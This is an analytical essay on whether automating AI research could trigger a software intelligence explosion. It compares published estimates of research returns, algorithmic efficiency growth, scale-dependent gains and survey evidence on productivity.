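Whether research effort grows as a power of efficiency depends on what AI systems contribute to research. In the simplest case, they add more researchers. If better software lets a model do the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. When AI systems do all the research and the efficiency of running them rises as fast as the efficiency of training them, R is proportional to A, so γ equals one and the condition λγ > β reduces to r > 1.

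Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this threshold with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they last three months and then four and a half, and progress slows. If they instead take three papers and then four and a half, they last one and a half months and then just over one, and an endless series of such doublings would be over in eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has also doubled.

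This version of the argument does not depend on the logarithmic curve, because the copies don't have to become more intelligent as long as their number grows and they can already do the whole job. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He suggests that it may be a lower bound, because a developer could also use some of the research to make the systems more intelligent.

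If AI systems instead contribute by becoming better researchers, the curve matters a great deal. Suppose that each extra point multiplies research effort by e^b, as in the earlier conversion from scores to useful output. With T fixed, R is then proportional to A^(ab), so γ equals ab and the condition becomes

r × a × b > 1

which is the product of three quantities that Cunningham and colleagues use. With r at 1.25 and a slope of 6.5, each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than 13% for progress to accelerate. At a slope of 4, the requirement rises to 22%.

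If usefulness in research grew with efficiency the way a chess program's odds of winning grow with computing power, γ would be about 0.6, and acceleration would require r to be above about 1.7. That is harder to achieve than a threshold of one, but much less discouraging than the case where research effort is proportional to the rating, in which acceleration is hopeless.

Counting copies is also flawed because it treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many necessary tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only humans can do. Progress makes AI more efficient at the tasks it can do, in proportion to A^η, and shrinks the share of tasks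 that only humans can do, in proportion to A^(−μ).

Acceleration now requires two conditions to hold together:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, lies between zero and one and is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. In effect, γ is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). If AI gets cheaper to run but learns new tasks too slowly, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If AI takes over new tasks but gets cheaper too slowly, a fixed stock of chips has less and less computing power for each task. At σ = 0.5, halving the human-only share quadruples the most that a given human staff could achieve. The human share never reaches zero in this model, so an explosion doesn't require full automation, but the share does have to keep shrinking fast enough.

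### A worked example

Suppose for simplicity that AI systems do all the research and γ is one. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

With r at 1.25, λ is 0.625 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.125), or about 92%, as long as the one before. The total time for an endless series of doublings is

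3 / (1 − 0.917) ≈ 36 months

so the model diverges after about three years. With r at 0.8, λ is 0.4, and each doubling takes 2^0.1 times as long as the last, or about 7% longer. The table includes the borderline case, r = 1, in which every doubling takes three months.

| Increase in efficiency | ECI points gained (slope 6.5) | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
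| 16-fold (4 doublings) | 18 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| about 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 45 | 42 | 30 | 21 |
| about a million-fold (20 doublings) | 90 | 125 | 60 | 30 |
| about a trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 180 | 627 | 120 | 35 |

The slope of the logarithmic curve affects only the column of points. If the curve were half as steep, a gain of 90 points would take 40 doublings instead of 20. That would delay the gain by only five months at r = 1.25, from month 30 to month 35, but by more than 40 years at r = 0.8. A shallow curve therefore slows progress severely below the threshold and only slightly above it, at least when AI contributes through the number of copies.

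The three columns are hard to tell apart in the first year, when the score rises by about 16 points at r = 0.8, 18 at r = 1 and 21 at r = 1.25. Measurement error could easily hide differences of that size. In the second year the gains are about 13, 18 and 36 points, so the fastest case stands out.

How soon that happens depends on β as well as r. Forethought's calculations ignore duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting λ to one. An r of 1.25 then implies a β of 0.8, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and the model diverges after 23 months instead of 36. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, and published central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of the threshold.

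Progress can be fast without accelerating. Burtsev shows that the general productivity of research affects the speed of progress but not the threshold for acceleration. If the first doubling took nine days instead of three months, every time in the table would be about a tenth as long, but at r = 0.8 each doubling would still take 7% longer than the last. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first year, even though progress slows throughout.

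All these figures assume that the exponents stay constant as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change, so a period of acceleration may be temporary. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth will diverge without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range. An r above one today is evidence that acceleration will continue, but research could become harder later, and an r below one could rise if AI systems discovered a more productive way to do research.

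## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The worked example above began with algorithmic efficiency doubling in three months, a rate of 16-fold a year. Most estimates of the real rate are lower, but central estimates range from about 1.5-fold to 20-fold a year. Much of that spread arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

### What compute does not explain

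Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually calculate it as a remainder. Economists do the same for technology in general. They take the growth of output, subtract the part that extra workers and machines explain, and attribute the rest to technical progress. In the conventional version for AI, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, researchers divide a measure of capability by training compute and treat the result as A. With a logarithmic score the division becomes a subtraction, and rearranging the earlier formula for steady progress gives

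g_A = (dS/dt) / a − g_T

Suppose the best score rises by 14 ECI points a year, as it has among reasoning models, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Algorithms must then be improving 1.9-fold a year if the slope is 6.5, or 7.4-fold if it is 4. The estimate varies this much because it is the difference between two large numbers, neither of which anyone knows well.

Training compute has become especially hard to estimate because few developers have disclosed it since 2024. Anson Ho observes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If training compute had not grown at all, better software would have to account for the whole 8.6- to 33-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

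Besides extra inference compute, the remainder includes better training data and progress in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and reason. Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress".

### From threefold to tenfold a year

The most widely used figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which algorithms improve exponentially with time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of just under three each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress than better algorithms did. The figure is now dated, as it covers only pretraining and stops before the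 first reasoning models.

The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. By Ho's own account, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker later made their own estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report it as 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training, while Ho lists it as threefold, with an interval from 2 to 40, and says it mostly covers pretraining.

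A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest training run that has reached it by each date. This requires no theory of how compute and algorithms combine, but few models reach any given level, so one unusual pair can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Aaron Scher used this method in 2025 and found a median fall of 16-fold a year. After allowing for the method's weaknesses, Scher's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

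Ho's best guess is that the total training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is higher than the older figure mainly because of post-training. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute, though they cost much more to run. Another comparison implies a slower fall of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

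Measuring the 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 doesn't require the subtraction, because the target stays fixed and researchers only have to time how long it takes to reach it. The fall averages about 2.5-fold a year over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. This figure includes some improvements that most other estimates leave out, because keeping chips busier shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

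The table compares these figures with an estimate of how fast prices are falling from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*. The last column converts each rate into ECI points, using slopes from 4 to 6.5 and assuming that algorithms help equally at every scale.

| Estimate | What falls | Fall per year | ECI points a year with training compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 4 to 7 |
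| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute for a given capability, mostly pretraining | 3- to 3.5-fold | 4 to 8 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given score across many benchmarks | about 6-fold | 7 to 12 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training compute, including post-training | about 10-fold | 9 to 15 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time needed to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | about 2.5-fold | 4 to 6 |
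| Roodman | Cost of reaching a given benchmark score, since 2023 | about 13-fold | does not apply |

If Ho is right that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, better software alone could have produced most or all of the recent gain of 14 points a year. If it falls only threefold, a developer whose training compute stopped growing would keep roughly a third to a half of that pace. Estimates of r, the returns to research, are also roughly twice as high at the tenfold rate as at the threefold rate.

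### Why prices fall faster

Roodman measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

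This is the cost of running a model, whereas A concerns the compute needed to train one, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run. This raises the training compute for that capability but lowers the price of using it.

Prices also depend on hardware costs and profit margins, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove both influences. Its estimate, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes it, uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition on margins, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall in price is about threefold a year. The measured rate also depends on the test. An earlier study that *The Price of Progress* cites found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year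 on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

The threefold figure probably matches the threefold estimate for pretraining only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the gains in running models mostly to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. As Epoch AI's essay notes, distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with less compute but doesn't let the largest training run reach a higher one.

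If the threefold figure is right, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could run three times as many copies of an equally capable model each year, or 13 times as many if the whole fall in price came from software. Neither increase would make the best model more capable, because that requires more efficient training at the largest scale the developer's chips allow.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

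*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of experiments to show that algorithmic progress was faster at large scales.

In the first set, they changed one component of a small language model at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training), and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The largest reduction came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given a factor of 21.7, so combining published improvements this way exaggerates their joint effect.

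Gundlach and colleagues then allowed for three improvements they had not tested: better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Including these, the total for 2012 to 2023 came to about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year. The method of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives 22,000-fold for the same period.

The second set of experiments explains much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how fast the loss above the floor fell as compute C increased. It fell like C^(−0.093) for Transformers and like C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to

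C^(0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.72

and its advantage grows like C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the saving. In the experiments the saving was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

They also built a Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at every scale. The only other change whose benefit grew with scale was DeepMind's 2022 correction of the balance between model size and training text. The old balance did little harm at small scales, but at very large scales the harm grows roughly with the square root of compute.

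When the estimate is extended to the training runs of 2023, the switch to the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these reductions come to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues give the rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The 2.5 figure matches the average rate implied by the 22,000-fold total, while the 2.1 figure comes from the revised version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

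These totals extrapolate from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations to the frontier runs of 2023, which the paper estimates used about 10^22. Even with the curves anchored to a measured result, the total saving could be anywhere from 485-fold to 36,000-fold if the true gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger. The evidence that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs is much stronger than the evidence for any particular saving at the frontier.

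Critics have also objected to the choice of methods. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online discussion, lists more than half a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments left out. Some of these might help at every scale, while others would strengthen the case for scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work that finds a sevenfold gain for a run of 10^22 operations and a larger one as compute grows.

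### A rate that depends on the starting point

When a new method's efficiency advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. They calculate that the models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers if the gain over Transformers is assumed to be a constant factor of two. No new algorithm is invented after the first model, so the 63% comes entirely from using the same method with more compute.

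The historical rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast efficiency would improve if the number of chips stopped growing. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought compares the actual 21,400-fold efficiency gain up to 2025 with the gain if every training run had stayed at 10^18 operations. That gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

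Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If each scale of compute makes new methods worthwhile, the record at 10^18 operations is weak evidence of what researchers might find at 10^27. An intelligence explosion that began after a large build-up of chips could start with many methods that nobody had yet had the compute to try. That makes the future rate more uncertain in both directions, but it gives no reason to expect many useful untried methods rather than few.

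### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how far scale dependence could go. Let C now stand for capability, measured in the same units as effective compute, so that the score is its logarithm. Instead of the usual C = A × T, suppose that

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. As long as A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in the normal way. Once A has overtaken T, capability is stuck at T² until compute grows.

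With T at 100, for example, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000. If T then doubles to 200, C quadruples to 40,000, because the extra compute also makes it possible to use algorithms that had no effect before. At a slope of 6.5, that doubling of compute adds 9 ECI points instead of the usual 4.5.

In this world, the usual way of estimating algorithmic progress would mislead badly. Dividing C by T to find A would give T itself whenever compute was the limit. Algorithms would then appear to improve four- or fivefold a year only because training compute was growing that fast.

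With a fixed stock of chips, models would then stop becoming more capable. AI researchers could go on making discoveries, but these would no longer raise the score, so the researchers themselves would not improve. Their number could still grow if each copy took less compute to run, since the formula covers only training. The developer could also increase T by moving chips from experiments to the final run. If final runs take only a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, this one-time shift might raise T up to tenfold and, with enough unused algorithms, C up to a hundredfold.

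In reply to their own example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing and the rewards were at large scale. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. By the same logic, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for ways to get more out of the runs those chips allow, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency to invent whatever current conditions make profitable.

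The GPT-2 comparison gives the reply some support. GPT-2's level of performance hasn't changed since 2019, so larger training runs can't explain the 700-fold fall in the time needed to reach it. A public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible has also shown that deliberate effort can speed up small training runs. But it hasn't shown that the same effort would improve the most capable models on the same compute, which a software intelligence explosion would require.

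Ho doubts that it would be easy to find innovations that greatly improve models without extra compute, and asks why nobody has found them already if there are many. Part of the answer is that developers had an easier way to improve their models, because their compute was growing more than fourfold a year. But they also had a strong incentive to find a method that worked at their existing scale, since it would have been worth billions. Ho now considers an explosion less likely because of scale dependence, but doesn't think this bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out.

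### Better data or better models

Scale dependence may not be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it would have risen nearly a million-fold in that time, and Ho doubts that the modest differences between the two models' designs could account for that.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues instead that most of the gain came from better training data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily and add synthetic data (text written by other models), often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Their spending fits this account, since at least one company that supplies training data had passed $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Millidge concedes that algorithms had recently begun to matter more again, with new optimisers,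 changes in model design and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

Gundlach and colleagues used a single dataset throughout their experiments, so their results can't settle the question. They note that newer datasets could have a larger effect than they allowed for, and cite an experiment that Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one publicly documented way of building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models using different combinations of the two, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

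At 10^19 operations, training on the newest text took 12.0 times less compute than training on the oldest to reach the same score. The newest model design reduced compute by only a factor of 3.7. Using both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. In logarithmic terms, the yearly improvement was about half as fast as the standard estimate of threefold a year.

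The largest training runs now use around 10^26 operations, ten million times as many as the biggest in this experiment, and the balance between data and design may be different at that scale. Carefully chosen text greatly helps a small model, which can absorb only a limited amount, but strict filtering leaves less text for a large model that could absorb more. Forethought cites a paper which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements in model design made extra compute usable by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that would hardly show up in a test on small models. Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning, the source of much of the progress since 2024.

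The 12-fold gain from data came at a constant budget of 10^19 operations, which is encouraging for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. Automated researchers could also choose and test datasets. But most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and once the worst text is gone, each further round of selection helps less. Cunningham and colleagues also suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for post-training, where AI systems could help design new practice tasks.

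Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the harder case, in which AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job and people would take years or decades to collect them. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. However, AI systems also use compute to produce their own data, because they have to attempt tasks, generate text and check the results. With a fixed stock of chips, this leaves the developer less compute for training and experiments.

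## Are the measured returns to AI research high enough for acceleration?

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the returns to research are

r = g_A / g_R

or the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple in a year, r is one. If efficiency rises ninefold while effort triples, r is two. Anyone who uses such a figure to predict what happens once AI systems take over the research assumes that machines and people run into the same diminishing returns.

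The formula also assumes that g_A has settled down. From the research equation,

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

and the ratio of the growth rates equals λ/β only when the left-hand side is zero. Suppose the true r is one, with λ and β both at 0.5, and that efficiency and effort have been tripling every year. Developers then start to expand their research ninefold a year. The measured ratio immediately drops to 0.5, because efficiency is still only tripling. It recovers to 0.75 after one year and 0.9 after two. Ideas have not become any harder to find than before, but anyone who measured r during those years would think so. Research effort in AI has surged since late 2022, so this is a real worry. Cunningham and colleagues accept steady growth as a reasonable approximation for the past, but don't expect it to hold if AI systems start to speed up research substantially.

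### The published estimates

Computer chess has some of the best data. Developers have frequently updated Stockfish, an open-source chess program, since 2013. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculated how much less computing each new version needed to play equally well. Efficiency rose fairly smoothly apart from a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

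Most estimates for AI itself are higher. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reported 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, using the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose 1.2 in a Forethought report that year, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The highest range comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which cites earlier Epoch AI estimates that r was 1.4 for computer vision, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. It also roughly estimates that r was around 4 for algorithms in general, because the median algorithm for large datasets improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Forethought then allows for up to a doubling of r because improvements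 such as fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture, though both adjustments are guesses. The resulting range is 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
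| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Forethought | Several fields, with adjustments | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency and all research inputs | about 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

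Most of the central estimates are above one, which favours acceleration, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of one. The estimates are also less independent than they look, since Forethought's range, Davidson and Houlden's figure and one of Ho and Whitfill's all draw on computer vision. If a field closer to frontier AI research behaved like chess, the same model would predict slowing progress.

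### Why better statistics may not be enough

Ho and Whitfill doubt their own numbers. In their November 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they argue that the existing data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize".

These estimates of r are shaky, as the one for language models shows. Ho and Whitfill got 1.89 when they measured research effort by counting papers. They also tried measuring it by the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 2.3-fold a year, and of its spending on compute, 3.7-fold a year. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes out at 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers.

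Neither measure is clearly right. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of wiring very deep networks that came from computer vision. OpenAI's own inputs leave out the academic research that the company learned from. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chess, where one could count only the people who work on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from so few people.

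They also report a more basic problem, which is that many measures of research effort predict progress no better than assuming effort has no effect. With data this weak, it is hard to distinguish an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.1.

The other half of the ratio is no more certain. For language models, researchers have an average rate of efficiency growth rather than a detailed series like Stockfish's, and their estimates of that rate differ enough to double r.

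Even a perfect estimate would have to be extrapolated to conditions nobody has observed. Jones wrote the research equation for whole economies, in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. With enough researchers, the equation predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. However, researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

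Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they discover with each. Another would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. They also wanted someone to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, which Patel and Han later did at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their teams receive. That would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

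Experiments also have limits. Only a company with enough compute for a frontier training run can test a method at that scale, and no experiment on today's models can show how hard research will be after another thousandfold gain in efficiency. But randomly assigning extra compute or labour would at least show its effect, which comparing two growth rates can't do.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress already meets their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, r × a × b > 1. The term b, the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, is the hardest to measure.

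They set r at one, since efficiency and effort both seem to have been tripling each year. Effort is an average of staff, experiment compute and the inference compute used to run AI systems for research, weighted by what developers spend on each. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which is the percentage change in research from 1% more of that input. Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

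The weights are mostly unknown, especially for inference compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of the calculation because inference was probably still a small part of spending and their efficiency figure dates from 2024.

With r at one and a slope of 6.5, the condition requires b to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, because one more ECI point takes 0.154 natural-log units of effective compute. With training compute fixed, better algorithms have to supply all of that increase, which takes an equal proportional increase in research effort when r is one. If a model that is one point better adds less research effort than that, the next point takes longer than the last. An increase of 0.154 log units is nearly 17% in ordinary terms, but Cunningham and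 colleagues round the log figure to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available check on b is a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its coding agent. Studies at that time had not shown convincingly that AI made engineers any faster, and one found that it slowed experienced developers down. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that Anthropic published with the model) gave the results of an internal survey, in which staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

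4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, well short of the threshold. To reach it, the gain over 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold.

That verdict depends heavily on r. The table uses a slope of 6.5 throughout and gives the requirement as an ordinary percentage.

| r | Basis | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 20% | 19-fold |
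| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 17% | 12-fold |
| 1.26 | Computer vision | 13% | 7-fold |
| 1.89 | Language models, by number of papers | 8.5% | 3.7-fold |
| 2.1 | Efficiency growing tenfold a year, effort threefold | 7.6% | 3.2-fold |

A true fourfold gain would be enough only in the last two of the five rows. The last row uses Ho's best guess for efficiency growth across all stages of training. If both that guess and the survey are right, AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration, unless research effort is growing much faster than threefold.

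### Is the fourfold gain real?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people judging their own productivity, and when the group METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, it got much lower answers, between 1.4 and 2 times. Over 16 points, those answers would mean a gain of only 2% to 4% per point. Also, the survey behind the fourfold figure appeared with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8. If the staff were describing a model that scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point was smaller than 9%.

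A fourfold gain in what people get done increases research less than fourfold, because research also uses experiment compute. If labour's share of research effort is one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, quadrupling labour's output multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 3% per point.

A separate calculation doesn't rely on surveys. Estimates from 2023 of how far developers can trade training compute against inference compute imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this figure by inference compute's share of research spending gives b. At 30%, inference would have to make up about half of research spending for b to reach 0.154, while at 15%, b would fall just short even if inference made up all of it. But these estimates combine two studies of different tasks and models, and they predate the reasoning models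 that made inference compute much more useful.

All of this suggests the feedback was too weak over the period as a whole, but it may be strong enough now. Cunningham and colleagues expect b to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would not show such a rise. If b started at zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and climbed steadily, it would have ended at twice its average. That is about 19% per point if the fourfold gain was real, which is above the threshold, but only about 9% if the true gain was twofold. The calculation therefore can't rule out that Anthropic passed the threshold before the survey, although that depends on accepting the doubtful fourfold figure.

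The slope of the index is also uncertain. If r stays at one, a slope of 4 instead of 6.5 raises the requirement to 28% per point. But when researchers calculate efficiency growth as the progress that compute does not explain, a shallower slope means more of the progress is attributed to algorithms, so r rises too. The requirement therefore depends on the product a × r, which equals the points that better software adds each year divided by the growth rate of research effort.

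If a yearly gain of 14 points comes with 4.5-fold growth in training compute, software accounts for about 4 of those points at a slope of 6.5 and 8 at a slope of 4. If research effort also triples each year, the requirement for acceleration is 30% per point at the steeper slope and 15% at the shallower one. If training compute did not grow at all, software would account for all 14 points, and the requirement would be about 8% at either slope. Extra inference compute supplied some of those points, so the true requirement would be higher. Still, a shallow logarithmic curve is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems if the estimate of fast algorithmic progress depends on that same curve.

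### Two returns instead of one

Tadepalli takes a different approach that uses no surveys of productivity. The model's two conditions, one for efficiency and one for the spread of automation, each become a return that must exceed one:

r_E = λη / β and r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns, r_E, correspond to the ordinary r. Capability returns, r_C, measure how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks relative to how fast research effort grows. They rise with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

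r_E depends on how much research work a given amount of inference compute can do, which Tadepalli estimates grows 2.5-fold a year. He gives half the weight to the roughly threefold yearly fall in the price of running open models, excluding hardware costs. He divides the rest equally among pretraining, computer vision and the small part of past progress that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Staff at frontier developers grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r_E of 1.07. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to maintain the pace of progress.

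Measuring r_C is harder, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the automated share from the time horizon. Assume that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, and that above a few hours, the share of research hours spent on tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates

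1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 60%

of the work that still needs humans. On METR's tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. At this rate, software alone cuts the human-only share of research by more than two thirds each year. With σ at 0.61, r_C comes out at 3.45.

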